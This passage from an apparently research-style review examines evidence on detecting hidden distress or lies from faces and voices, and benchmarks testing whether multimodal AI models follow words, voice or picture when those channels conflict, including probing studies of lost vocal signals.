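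Stanley and Webster (2019) give the most detail in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*. They randomly assigned 148 people aged 60 to 87 to 75 minutes of facial training with Ekman's tool, training in verbal cues such as the amount of detail in a story, or puzzles and questionnaires. Before and after the session, everyone judged whether people in videos were lying about their opinions on subjects such as euthanasia.

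| Group | Lies and truths judged correctly before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facial training | 63.7% | 52.1% |
| Puzzles and questionnaires | 50.8% | 57.6% |

The group with verbal training started at 54.5% and did not change significantly. Facial training raised recognition of micro-expressions from 39% to 52%, but the skill didn't carry over to detecting lies. The facial group's drop to 52.1% in lie detection probably overstates any harm, since that group happened to start well ahead and an unusually good first score tends to fall on a second try. Each score was also based on only a few videos.

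Döllinger and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained 67 people once a week for three weeks. Training on micro-expressions made people better at recognizing micro-expressions, but not longer expressions in face and voice, and it gave no advantage in picking up patients' emotional cues. A model trained on micro-expression clips might likewise get better at recognizing micro-expressions but not other emotional signals.

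### What research on lying adds

A user who says "I'm fine" to hide distress is telling a small lie, so research on lie detection is relevant. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) summarises the two best-known meta-analyses. DePaulo and colleagues combined 116 studies and concluded that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint." A discrepancy between channels was among their stronger cues, which gives some support to treating a mismatch as a warning sign. Bond and DePaulo combined more than 25,000 judgments of whether someone was lying and found that 54% were correct, when guessing would get 50%. Police investigators and psychiatrists did no better than anyone else.

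Even the faint cues to lying may be weaker than published studies suggest. Brennen and Magnussen describe a simulation by Luke in which every cue was useless, samples were small and mainly positive results were published. The simulated literature could look like the real one. They also note that some people seem more credible than others whether or not they are lying, which is another reason to compare users with their own usual behavior.

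Patterson and colleagues describe a US airport security programme in which about 3,000 officers used a 92-item checklist that included exaggerated yawning, rapid blinking and hand-wringing. The programme cost an estimated $1.5 billion between 2007 and 2015, and government auditors concluded that the research did not support using such signs to identify deception.

These results concern human judges, and a machine might use cues that people overlook. Most of the lies were about facts, opinions or crimes. A polite "I'm fine" probably puts less pressure on the speaker than a lie about a theft, so it may produce even fewer cues.

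### Does software detect a feeling or a movement?

Software that infers emotion from a face has to measure how the face moved and then work out what the movement means. By 2019 it was already fairly good at measuring. Barrett and colleagues report over 90% agreement with expert coders on posed, well-lit faces, and under 83% on everyday images. Newer systems probably do better. But even perfect measurement would not reliably show what a person feels, because facial movements and feelings are only loosely linked.

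Research on automatic micro-expression recognition mostly tests whether a model can predict the label on a facial movement. A high score in MEGC2026, the competition described earlier, would show that a model can do this. To find out whether it can also predict a feeling, researchers would have to compare its output with what people privately reported. The nearest recent evidence comes from software that reads ordinary expressions, and most of it is discouraging.

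In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people experienced an automated car with a dynamic driving style as a pedestrian crossed its path. Facial emotion recognition software classified the face as neutral throughout both rounds of the event for 15 of the 24 people in the analysis. The researchers compared the footage with people's comfort ratings and found that the software hadn't missed any visible reaction, so better software wouldn't have helped.

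*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) found the opposite mistake when it compared software's facial readings with what users of a conversational agent said they felt. Disgust and anger made up 25 of the software's 40 readings, although users mostly reported happiness, calmness or attention. Of the eight times users said they were attentive, the software labelled five as disgust. It is likely to misread someone concentrating on a long form in the same way.

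Faces match self-reports better when feelings are strong or happy. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, about a computer tutor, reports that facial software and students' own reports agreed 75.6% of the time once the researchers had grouped similar emotions together. Agreement was 84% for happiness but 7% for surprise, and it was more than ten percentage points higher when students gave their feelings the top rating. Weak feelings seem to show little on the face. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, 40 people rated how pleasant they found various images, and the correlation between these ratings and the happiness in their faces was −0.08. Mild irritation with a form is probably closer to these weak feelings than to joy.

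### How far a mismatch should shift belief

The table applies the ratios to two users. One is an ordinary user with a 3% chance of hiding distress. The other has mentioned a death in the family, and the assistant puts the chance at 30%.

| Evidence | Ratio | 3% becomes | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A micro-expression, if equally common in sincere displays, as Porter and ten Brinke found | 1 | 3% | 30% |
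| The verdict of a human judge who is right 54% of the time about both lies and truths | 1.17 | 3.5% | 33% |
| An expected face with a 22% hit rate and an invented 11% false-alarm rate | 2 | 5.8% | 46% |
| A negative expression of up to 0.5 seconds, as in Matsumoto and Hwang's experiment | 5.7 | 15% | 71% |

A ratio of about 2 seems a reasonable working figure for a strained look or a flat voice. It allows for a real link between feelings and faces, and for the many other causes of the same look. A clear change from the user's earlier behaviour might justify 3, and a single micro-expression should count for almost nothing. The assistant shouldn't multiply the ratios for face and voice, because a single cause, such as a bad back, could affect both.

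With a ratio of 2, the mismatch never settles what the user feels. What the assistant already knows matters far more, since the mention of a death raised the estimate from 3% to 30% before the face was considered. The mismatch can still justify offering a break when missing distress would be harmful, because it raises a 3% estimate to 5.8%, just over the 5% threshold worked out earlier. It can't justify telling users that they are upset, or recording that they are.

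The false-alarm rate is the number most worth measuring. It is still unknown, partly because researchers have concentrated on how people perceive faces. *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 review, describes this emphasis and argues for more work on how people produce expressions. A decisive study would record people during ordinary tasks with an assistant that asks aloud how they are doing. Immediately afterwards, each person would report privately what they felt, whether they had held anything back and what else was going on, such as pain or noise. The researchers would then use rules they had published beforehand to test whether adding the voice and face improved on a prediction from the words and situation alone.

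The study would have to be large, because hidden distress is uncommon. If 300 people answered once a day for 30 days and 3% of the answers hid distress, there would be 270 such answers. If the strained look accompanied 22% of those and 11% of the rest, it would appear about 59 times with hidden distress and about 960 times without it. That should be enough to tell whether the look is twice as common with hidden distress or equally common either way. Private reports still wouldn't identify people who deny their distress to themselves. Physical measurements can't identify them yet either, since Barrett and colleagues found none that reliably identifies an emotion, so researchers would have to follow participants for months and see who later sought help.

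## Which channel current models follow

A strained look may justify roughly doubling the odds that a user is hiding distress, but an assistant can act on this only if facial expressions affect its model's answers. Researchers check this with conflict tests, in which they give a model material whose channels point to different emotions and compare its answers with what each channel suggests by itself. A model that consistently follows one channel, regardless of the evidence, has a modality bias.

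The tests published in 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other. Depending on the test, models follow the words, the soundtrack or the picture. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in which signals the researchers set against each other.

### Words against voice

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, compared words with tone of voice. Their test, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about short recordings, in four groups:

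- 3,428 questions pair neutral words with an emotional voice, as when an actor says "It's eleven o'clock" angrily.
- 3,155 use speech whose words and tone express the same emotion.
- 381 use sarcastic lines from television shows, where words and tone conflict.
- 975 use sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs.

When a recording contained words, each model received the transcript, the recording or both. A model that received only the recording could still rely on what the speaker said. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models and the score for always choosing the most common emotion.

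| Group | Most common emotion every time | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sound and transcript | Qwen2.5-Omni, sound | Qwen2.5-Omni, sound and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 19.8 |
| Words and voice agree | 26.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| No words | 32.6 | 15.7 | – | 22.7 | – |

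Qwen2.5-Omni shows the clearest sign of a bias towards words. Its score for recognising the emotion in the voice fell from 34.0% to 19.8% (top row) when a transcript was added, even though the transcript only repeated words already in the recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, so the bias isn't universal. The wording of the questions also changed with the input, which may explain part of either result.

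On sarcasm, most of the models did no better than giving the same answer every time. But they weren't taking the words literally either. When they received the sound, they labelled a large share of the clips "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever the correct label was. They had apparently detected that something was off but couldn't identify what the speaker felt. That might be enough for the user whose form has crashed three times, because an assistant can apologise and fix the form without telling ridicule from anger.

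Chen and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on the words than on how they are spoken. But in the bottom row, where the clips contain no words, all five models that took in sound did worse than the constant answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled most of the laughs and sighs "neutral". Some of the "neutral" answers elsewhere therefore probably come from a tendency to default to "neutral" when uncertain, rather than from the words.

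Jing and Laban cite an experiment by Billa in which text and voice contradicted each other. Audio models followed the text far more often than the voice, even when told to trust the voice.

### Words against everything else

A speaker's face could help where the tone is hard to read. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, tested whether models use it when the words mislead. They built a set of video clips called MR-Bench-H in three steps:

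1. They collected 2,040 candidate clips in which one channel alone seemed to give the wrong impression of the speaker's overall sentiment. The clips came from seven collections, including sarcastic lines, television dialogue and acted conversations.
2. Four text-only language models read the transcripts. Where the words were supposed to mislead, a clip stayed only if most of the models got the sentiment wrong. This and a matching check on the other clips left 1,337.
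3. Three people judged each clip from the transcript, then from the muted video, then from the full recording. A clip stayed only if most of them recovered the correct label from the full recording and the misleading one from the misleading channel.

This left 900 clips. In 620 of them the words are misleading, as when a beaming child says that grandpa has come to scold their father. In the other 280 the words are reliable, but a facial expression or gesture is misleading.

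Every model answered the same question, "Is the overall sentiment expressed by the speaker positive or negative?", so guessing would get about half right. On the 620 clips with misleading words, the models with no special training for the task scored between 5.5% and 32.7%. On the other 280, they scored between 89.6% and 99.3%. So they usually gave the sentiment of the words, whether or not it was correct.

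In one comparison, three models that take in pictures and text judged the muted video alone, then the same video with its transcript. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy on the misleading clips by 46.1 to 53.1 percentage points, so the words led the models to change answers they had got right from the picture.

Sun and colleagues separated the voice from the other two channels. Their EmoMM collection has 4,000 clips, half in Chinese and half in English, labelled on a five-step scale from negative to positive. The Chinese clips already had an overall label and one for each channel. For the English clips, five trained annotators rated the text, sound and picture separately. Sun and colleagues then selected clips in which exactly one channel's label was the opposite of the overall label. Models were right most often when the words agreed with the overall label, less often when the voice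 did, and least often when the picture did. If the three kinds of mismatch are about equally common, models were wrong most often when the words conflicted with the overall label and least often when the picture did.

Sun and colleagues also measured each channel's contribution to accuracy. They added the picture to every possible combination of the other channels and took a weighted average of the gains. If a is the accuracy with a given set of channels, W the words, V the voice and P the picture, the picture's contribution is

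⅓ [a(P) − a(none)] + ⅙ [a(W, P) − a(W)] + ⅙ [a(V, P) − a(V)] + ⅓ [a(W, V, P) − a(W, V)].

As an invented example, suppose a model scores 20% with no channels, 45% with words alone, 40% with voice alone and 30% with the picture alone. It scores 50% with words and voice, 48% with words and picture, 43% with voice and picture, and 51% with all three. Averaged over every order in which the channels could be added, the picture contributes about 4.7 of the 31 points gained, or 15%. In EmoMM, the picture's share was 33.3% when all the channels agreed with the label and 20.8% when at least one contradicted it.

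The picture's share measures how useful the picture was to a model, which depends partly on how well the model reads pictures. The fall therefore doesn't prove that models ignore faces in a conflict. Given only the picture, models were 16.0 points less accurate on conflicting clips than on agreeing ones, while the drops for words and voice were about 10 points. Part of the picture's smaller share comes from expressions that were harder to read even on their own.

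EmoMM also includes a stronger model than most of these tests do, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 59.9% on agreeing clips and 56.2% on conflicting ones, while the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. The test portion has only about 800 clips, so the difference between the two models' drops could easily be chance. Conflict clearly didn't cause a large drop for Gemini 3 Pro, but these scores don't show which channel it followed.

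### Sound against picture

Han and colleagues found that models rely on the sound and neglect the picture. They tested the models on their collection, CA-MER, which has three sets of 500 clips. In one set only the picture matches the correct emotion, in another only the sound does, and in the third both do. The models explained the speaker's emotion in their own words, and ChatGPT extracted the emotion words from each explanation for comparison with the label. The table gives the accuracy as a percentage.

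| Model | Input | Only the picture is right | Only the sound is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Sound and text | 29.4 | 53.4 | 47.7 |
| Chat-UniVi | Picture and text | 43.4 | 42.3 | 50.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Sound, picture and text | 49.4 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Sound, picture and text | 47.7 | 59.9 | 59.2 |

Emotion-LLaMA, a model built for emotion recognition, scored 12 points lower when only the picture was right than when only the sound was. With 500 clips in each set, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points. Three raters also scored the model's explanations from 1 to 10 on 100 clips from each set, giving an average of 5.65 when only the picture was right and 6.39 when only the sound was.

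Chat-UniVi received no sound, so it should have scored much higher when the picture was right than when it was wrong, but its scores were almost the same. SALMONN, which received no picture, shows the expected gap, at 24 points. Either the picture labels are less dependable than the sound labels or the faces are hard for a model to read. In both cases, Emotion-LLaMA could favour the sound partly because the sound was clearer, as the inverse-variance rule would recommend.

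*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed pictures far more often than sounds or text. Each model received a picture, a sound and a sentence that indicated three different things, with a question that avoided words like "see" and "hear". The 8,000 items are divided equally among animals, environments, musical instruments and emotions. The picture is either a photograph or an image of a written statement such as "A cat is involved here", and the sound is either a real recording or a computer voice reading a statement.

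The table gives the percentage of answers that matched only one source when the picture was a photograph and the sound was a real recording. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some answers matched two sources or none.

| Model | Picture | Sound | Sentence | Acknowledged the conflict or declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
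| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.3 | 0.9 | 25.1 | 2.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.1 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 4.3 |

Across five models and four combinations of formats, models followed the picture more often than any other channel in 18 of 20 cases. But the format had a large effect. When a spoken statement replaced the recording, the share of Gemma 4's answers that followed the sound rose from 0.9% to 25.4%. When a written statement replaced the photograph, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that followed the picture fell from 68.9% to 37.6%.

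The order of the inputs also mattered. When the picture and the sound were both statements, Gemma 4 followed the picture 75.9% of the time if it came first and 17.4% if it came in the middle. Qwen2.5-Omni tended to favour whatever came last. A live assistant receives alternating video frames and slices of sound, so it is hard to predict from either pattern how the assistant would respond to the user's strained look.

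### Why the winner changes

| Test | What disagreed | What models had to do | What the answers mostly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISTEN | Words and tone in one recording | Choose an emotion, often including "neutral" | Words in some models, with many "neutral" answers |
| MR-Bench-H | Words and the rest of a clip | Choose positive or negative | Words |
| EmoMM | Words, voice and picture in a clip | Choose a step from negative to positive | Words, then voice, then picture |
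| CA-MER | Soundtrack and picture in a clip | Explain the emotion freely | Soundtrack |
| Tri-PvP | Picture, sound and sentence from unrelated sources | Answer an open question | Picture |

CA-MER's result is probably further evidence that models follow words. Its soundtracks contain dialogue, and the written explanation for the clip about the dumplings relies on both what the characters say and how they say it. A model that used only the words would therefore appear to follow the sound. Researchers could separate the effects of words and voice by giving models soundtracks with the speech filtered until the words were unintelligible, as Gesn and Ickes did with human observers.

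Tri-PvP differs from the other tests because its conflicting signals don't come from one person. An emotion item might combine a photograph of one actor, the voice of another and a sentence about neither. In the terms of Körding and colleagues' model, the signals have no common cause, so there's nothing to reconcile, and describing the photograph may be the most natural response. Piao and colleagues also report results for all four subject areas together, so the preference for pictures may come more from items about things like cats and saxophones than from items about faces. They did show that models tend to favour photographs over written statements, and spoken statements over other recordings, but their test items are very different from a recording of one person talking to a camera.

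The available answers also affect which channel a model appears to follow. MR-Bench-H requires a choice between a cheerful sentence and a sad face, even when the model favors neither. LISTEN often allows "neutral", and models frequently choose it. For the user's flat "I'm fine, let's carry on", a model might answer "positive" when it has to pick one signal and "neutral" when that option is available, even if it weighs the words and the voice the same way both times.

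When one speaker's face, voice and words conflict, the models tested most likely follow words first, voice second and face last. The evidence for putting words first is the strongest, because it comes from three tests with different clips and questions. The evidence for voice over face is weaker, since it rests on EmoMM and on CA-MER's mixed soundtracks. Most of the models were small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did better than the small models in some of the same tests, so a developer would need to test the particular model that the assistant uses.

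### Mismatch in ordinary recordings

In most of these tests, the researchers chose or constructed clips with a strong clash. Jing and Laban instead used the mismatch score described earlier to measure how much words and voice differed in three existing collections, then checked whether models made more mistakes when the mismatch was larger. The collections contain scripted emotional sentences, lines from the television series *Friends*, and online videos of people giving their opinions.

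OpenAI's GPT-audio made more errors on recordings with higher mismatch scores when it received both the transcript and the sound. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of an error by an estimated 1.25 for the scripted sentences, 1.15 for *Friends* and 1.20 for the online videos, after adjusting for the emotion, the length of the recording and several other factors. These effects are modest. With one of the prompts, the model misjudged about 42% of the *Friends* lines, and odds 1.15 times as high would raise that to 45%.

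Jing and Laban argue that the model must be using the voice, because otherwise a mismatch would hurt its performance no more with sound than without. Their results support this for the scripted sentences, where a larger mismatch went with fewer errors when the model received only the transcript. For the online videos, a mismatch hurt performance about as much with sound as without, and for *Friends* the difference could have been due to chance.

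The effect was also fragile. Neither Qwen2.5-Omni nor GLM-4-Voice showed a clear penalty in *Friends* or the online videos, though the researchers tested them on fewer recordings. GPT-audio gave no usable answer for about 15% of the online videos, and the penalty there nearly disappeared when the researchers counted those cases as errors. Ordinary mismatch seems to make at least one model slightly more likely to err, but we can't tell from these results which channel the model followed.

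A transcript can leave out a lot of emotional information. A *Friends* line such as "Oh, that's so Monica" can be affectionate or sarcastic. In almost a quarter of the *Friends* lines with a large mismatch, the voice pointed to the correct emotion and the words pointed to the wrong one. Among the scripted sentences, whose words state the emotion outright, the figure was about 3%.

### Solving 94.4% of the clips without sound or pictures

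A control by Wang and colleagues shows why scores on conflicting clips are easy to misread. They took a text-only language model, which solved 34 of the 620 clips with misleading words, and swapped "positive" and "negative" in all its answers. The reversed answers were correct for 94.4% of the clips, nearly three times the score of the best model without special training, even though the text-only model had received no sound or picture.

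The trick works because there are only two possible answers. If a model is wrong 94% of the time, its opposite is right 94% of the time. The clips also make this likely by design, since a clip with misleading words stayed in the set only if most of the text-only models on the panel had misread it. The reversed answers were useless on the 280 clips where the words were a good guide:

| Strategy | Words mislead (620 clips) | Words are a good guide (280 clips) | Average of the two |
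|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | 5.5% | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| Reverse the words | 94.4% | 0.7% | 47.6% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Averaged over the two sets, both strategies score no better than guessing. The best model without special training scored 32.7% on the misleading clips and would average between 61% and 66%, depending on its score on the other set. That is better than guessing, so it made some use of the face or voice.

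Always answering "negative" is correct for 61.9% of the clips with misleading words, because most of them are sarcastic or otherwise negative. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the collections the clips came from, and it scored 58.8%, which is far above 32.7% but below the score for always answering "negative".

A developer who looked only at the misleading clips might therefore reward a model for distrusting everything a user says. If words mislead in 5% of ordinary conversation (an invented figure) and the rates in the table apply, following the words would be right 0.95 × 99.3% + 0.05 × 5.5% ≈ 95% of the time, and reversing them about 5%. An assistant that reversed every "I'm fine" would offer sympathy to many people who really are fine. But a model that follows the words fails on nearly all the cases where the face and voice matter, so the overall score is misleading too.

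The best protection is to report results on both kinds of clip and to test the same model with and without each channel. CA-MER does the first, so a model that always followed the sound would do well on one of its sets and badly on another.

### Who decided the right answer?

Machine-learning researchers call the label that counts as correct the ground truth. When the channels conflict, choosing a test's ground truth means deciding which evidence to believe, so the choice affects which models look biased.

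Han and colleagues chose their labels by majority vote. GPT-4o labelled the sound and the picture, Emotion-LLaMA labelled the two combined, and three annotators then checked all the labels. A clip went into one of the sets only if the combined label matched the sound label, the picture label or both, which excluded clips whose sound and picture labels agreed with each other but not with the combined one. The final label of every clip they kept was therefore the combined one, and the other two votes only decided which set the clip went into.

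This gave Emotion-LLaMA a great deal of influence over the labels it was later tested against. If it leans towards the sound, it will sometimes have chosen the sound's emotion for a clip in which the face was right. Unless the annotators noticed, that clip would have gone into the set where only the sound is right, and Emotion-LLaMA could then be marked correct for repeating its mistake. The annotators probably caught many such errors. The model scored only 48% to 60%, which suggests that they changed a good number of its labels, that its free explanations differed from its short labels, or both. Still, the 12-point gap could be wider or narrower with labels made without Emotion-LLaMA.

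MR-Bench-H has better labels in this respect, because people judged each clip without suggestions from the tested models. Agreement among the three annotators was high for emotion (kappa 0.75). However, the clips are unusually clear. A clip was kept only if the text-only models misread the transcript and most of the annotators then agreed about what each version conveyed. A mildly positive sentence in a flat voice would probably have been excluded. People agree less on finer judgments, and the five annotators who rated the separate channels of EmoMM's English clips reached a kappa of 0.54.

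The models in Jing and Laban's main experiment received one *Friends* line at a time, while the people who labelled the lines could follow the whole conversation. In a sample of 704 lines, adding the earlier dialogue raised GPT-audio's accuracy with sound from 52.3% to 56.5%. Some errors that look like a failure to weigh the voice may therefore come from not having the earlier dialogue.

When a model receives the recording of a sarcastic clip in LISTEN, the correct answer is the emotion in the speaker's delivery. An answer based on the words is therefore wrong by definition, as it was for the birthday greeting in Peng and colleagues' test set.

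Piao and colleagues, by contrast, treated none of the channels as correct. They had deliberately made all three equally reliable, so they counted an answer as unbiased if it acknowledged the conflict, described all three channels without choosing one, or declined to answer. Of these tests, theirs comes closest to the view that an assistant should leave the conflict unresolved. When the test used a photograph and a real recording, hardly any answers counted as unbiased.

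More answers counted as unbiased when all three sources were statements, but they weren't equally helpful. Qwen2.5-Omni gave an unbiased answer 60.1% of the time, and in 84% of those answers it declined to decide or asked for clarification. Gemini 3 Flash gave one only 11.6% of the time, but it almost never refused and usually described what each source contained. Telling the user "I can't determine how you feel" would score as well as offering a short break. Neither reply would score in MR-Bench-H, where the only correct answers are "positive" and "negative".

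### Perceived emotion again

The labels in all these tests come from observers, from models that observers checked, or from the emotion an actor set out to portray. When a model follows the "wrong" channel, its answer differs from the label, but the person in the clip may not have felt the labeled emotion.

The choice of labels can reverse a result. In a hypothetical set of 100 conflicting clips, observers side with the face every time, but 60 of the speakers say afterwards that their words were accurate and 40 say their faces were. Judged by the observers' labels, a model that always follows the words scores 0 and one that always follows the face scores 100. Judged by the speakers' labels, they score 60 and 40. A developer who wanted to know whether the user with the form really was fine would draw opposite conclusions about which model is better, depending on the labels.

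Some recordings, including the monologues in El-Tawil and colleagues' study, come with the speakers' own ratings. Researchers could give an omni-modal model the monologues whose words and voice differ most and score its answers against those ratings. Tests of the face would need video, such as the filmed stories in Zaki and colleagues' experiment. Most of the 11 speakers in that experiment probably meant what they said, so a useful test would need many more speakers, including some who had a reason to hold back.

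## Why models discount a channel, and whether this can be corrected

If a model takes "I'm fine, let's carry on" as cheerful when it was said in a flat voice, the flat tone may never have reached the language model, may have reached it without affecting the answer, or may have counted for too little against the words. Each of these faults needs a different repair. For example, giving the voice more weight doesn't help a system that receives only a transcript.

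### Signals that never arrive

A cascade drops the voice by design, and a model that samples one frame a second drops most brief expressions. Models that take in sound directly can lose the voice too. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* traces a frustrated tone through MiMo-Audio, an open model that converts its audio encoder's output into a limited set of codes before the language model receives it. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one piece of information in a network's internal numbers. Given a frustrated and a neutral recording of the same request, the probe had to pick the frustrated one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.69 in the middle of the encoder and 0.55 after the conversion into codes. Most of the information about frustration was lost before it reached the language model, so no change to that model's attention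 could recover it.

The remedy here is a better input. Peng and colleagues, for example, combine an encoder from a speech recogniser with one from a speech generator. On their test of clashing tone and words, their full system, DAS, got 59.4% right, compared with 47.3% for a classifier that used only the recogniser's encoder and 29.2% for one that used only the generator's. They chose how many segments of the voice to keep partly by the score on this same test, which inflates the result a little, since doubling the number gave 56.8%.

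DAS did much worse than Qwen2.5-Omni on two unfamiliar collections without deliberate conflict between signals, scoring 51.1% against 70.6% on one and 68.1% against 87.9% on the other. A developer who replaced a general model with DAS would get better results when the signals conflict, as in a sarcastic birthday greeting, but worse results on ordinary material.

### Signals that arrive but don't reach the answer

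The frustration study also shows what happens when the emotional signal does reach the model. It used 353 tasks from four standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions. A speech synthesiser produced four versions of each task, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated tone of voice, for a total of 1,412 clips. The same synthetic voice spoke all four versions. Eight models did the tasks and, in a separate request for each clip, were told to ignore the content and label the tone "neutral" or "frustrated".

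When only the voice was frustrated, none of the eight models labelled more than 3.1% of the clips "frustrated". These included recent models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the problem isn't limited to older systems. Ten people judged 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks and were right 65.3% of the time. They labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones "frustrated". On the same excerpts, the models were right 48% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

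The researchers also checked whether the models could recognise emotion in a voice at all. Seven of the eight models labelled actors' strong anger "frustrated" in 73% to 100% of clips and never gave neutral clips that label. The models could therefore detect some vocal emotion, but they missed a mild signal that people often catch.

The instruction to ignore the content had little effect. When the wording was frustrated and the voice neutral, the models labelled the tone "frustrated" in 40% to 75% of clips. A developer can't fix this kind of bias just by telling the model to attend to the voice.

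The frustrated voice may have been missing from the models' internal representations, or present but unused. The researchers could probe only the two open models to find out, because they had no access to the internals of the others.

| Where the probe looked | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.55 |
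| Middle of the language model, at the sound tokens | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| End of the language model, where it produces the answer | 0.61 | 0.54 |

In MiMo-Audio, the signal had fallen to chance level by the time the model answered. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the drop was small, and the margin of error at the last stage (0.56 to 0.67) extends up to the encoder's score. Qwen2.5-Omni still had some information about the voice when it answered, yet it never chose the label "frustrated" for clips with a frustrated voice and neutral wording.

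The voice did have some influence when the words were frustrated too. Three models were then more likely to report frustration the more strongly the two voices differed. From the quarter of tasks with the weakest vocal difference to the quarter with the strongest, the rate at which they reported frustration rose by 13.6 percentage points for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and by 11.4 for Qwen2.5-Omni. With neutral wording, it barely rose. The researchers suggest that the voice counts only once the words have raised the possibility of frustration. That would be especially bad for the user with the form, whose words give no hint of a problem.

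Stable task accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is robust to a user's frustration, because the model may not have registered it. This was the problem with frustrated voices, which made no detectable difference to accuracy in seven of the eight models. Frustrated wording also left accuracy unchanged, but the models had registered the frustration in that case, so the researchers count only that result as genuine robustness. The eighth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher when the voice was frustrated, though it almost never reported any frustration.

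An obvious weakness of the study is its synthesised voices. The researchers requested strong frustration from the synthesiser but got something mild. A separate emotion classifier's top label was "neutral" for 82% of the frustrated clips, and people were wrong a third of the time. Real users may sound different, but a mild signal is the relevant kind for the flat "I'm fine".

*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with recordings of four people reading the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispering and laughing. Probes in the audio encoders of four open models identified the style 82% to 85% of the time at best, compared with 14% for guessing. The researchers then asked three of the models to describe the tone in their own words.

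| Model | Right about the tone | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.7% | 0.98 |
| Chroma-4B | 22.6% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53.7% | 0.27 |

The leakage ratio measures whether a model's description of the tone depends on the sentence or on its delivery:

leakage = NMI(answer, sentence) / (NMI(answer, sentence) + NMI(answer, style)),

where NMI is the mutual information between two things, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A ratio near 1 means that the sentence decides the answer. The measure exaggerates the role of the sentence, because there are many sentences and only seven styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratios fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02, in the same order. In one example, Chroma called "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing.

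Qwen2-Audio retained the information. Probes could identify the style 78% to 80% of the time in every layer of its language model, compared with 74% in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni described the tone far better. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because Qwen2-Audio learned only to produce text, while Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which encouraged the use of tone. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in age and in the projector between encoder and language model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

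Even Qwen2.5-Omni recognised extreme styles much better than subtle ones. It identified 94% of whispers and 85% of laughter but only 30% of sad readings, some of which it called "sleepy". It also scored zero on mild frustration, so it would probably miss a flat voice too.

Koduru and colleagues tried to fix Qwen2-Audio by retraining only its projector, rewarding it for making the style easy to identify and penalising it for making the content easy to identify. The leakage ratio hardly changed, from 0.977 to 0.979. They conclude that a projector this simple can't separate style from content. But the projector may not have been the problem, because probes could already find the style in its output. Qwen2-Audio's language model seems not to use that information.

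### Signals with too little weight

In some models, a channel does affect the answer, but the model follows another channel whenever the two disagree. Three research groups have looked inside such models to find out why.

Han and colleagues, whose models followed the soundtrack, attribute this to the number of tokens. Emotion-LLaMA represents a clip with 256 picture tokens and one sound token. In the middle layers, where such models do most of their combining of sound and picture, the sound token received an attention weight of more than 0.15, while no picture token received much more than 0.001. Han and colleagues think the model learns to rely on the compact sound token because the picture's information is spread thinly over many noisy tokens.

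They tested this by training new versions of the model with more and more copies of the sound token, which add no information. Accuracy rose on clips where only the picture was right and fell on clips where only the sound was right. With 256 of each, the bias had reversed, and the model did better when the picture was right. Scores on clips where the two agreed didn't change much.

The direction of this effect is surprising, because copying the sound token ought to strengthen the sound. Suppose the sound token has an attention score of 5 and each of the 256 picture tokens has a score of 0. The sound then gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 256), or about 37%, of the attention. With 256 copies at the same score, it would get over 99%. The new versions must therefore have learned different scores during training. The experiment is good evidence that the balance of tokens shapes what a model learns, but it doesn't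 show that token count favours one channel in a finished model.

Sun and colleagues found a related pattern in models that follow the words. For each channel they calculated the average attention per token, which is

(total attention on the channel's tokens) / (number of those tokens).

Suppose 2,000 video tokens receive 30% of a model's attention and 20 word tokens receive 20%. The video receives more attention in total, but each word token receives about 67 times as much as each video token. In clips where the channels conflicted, the more attention per token a channel received, the more often the model was right when that channel was right. Video received the least attention per token in every layer, and words received the most in the middle and later layers.

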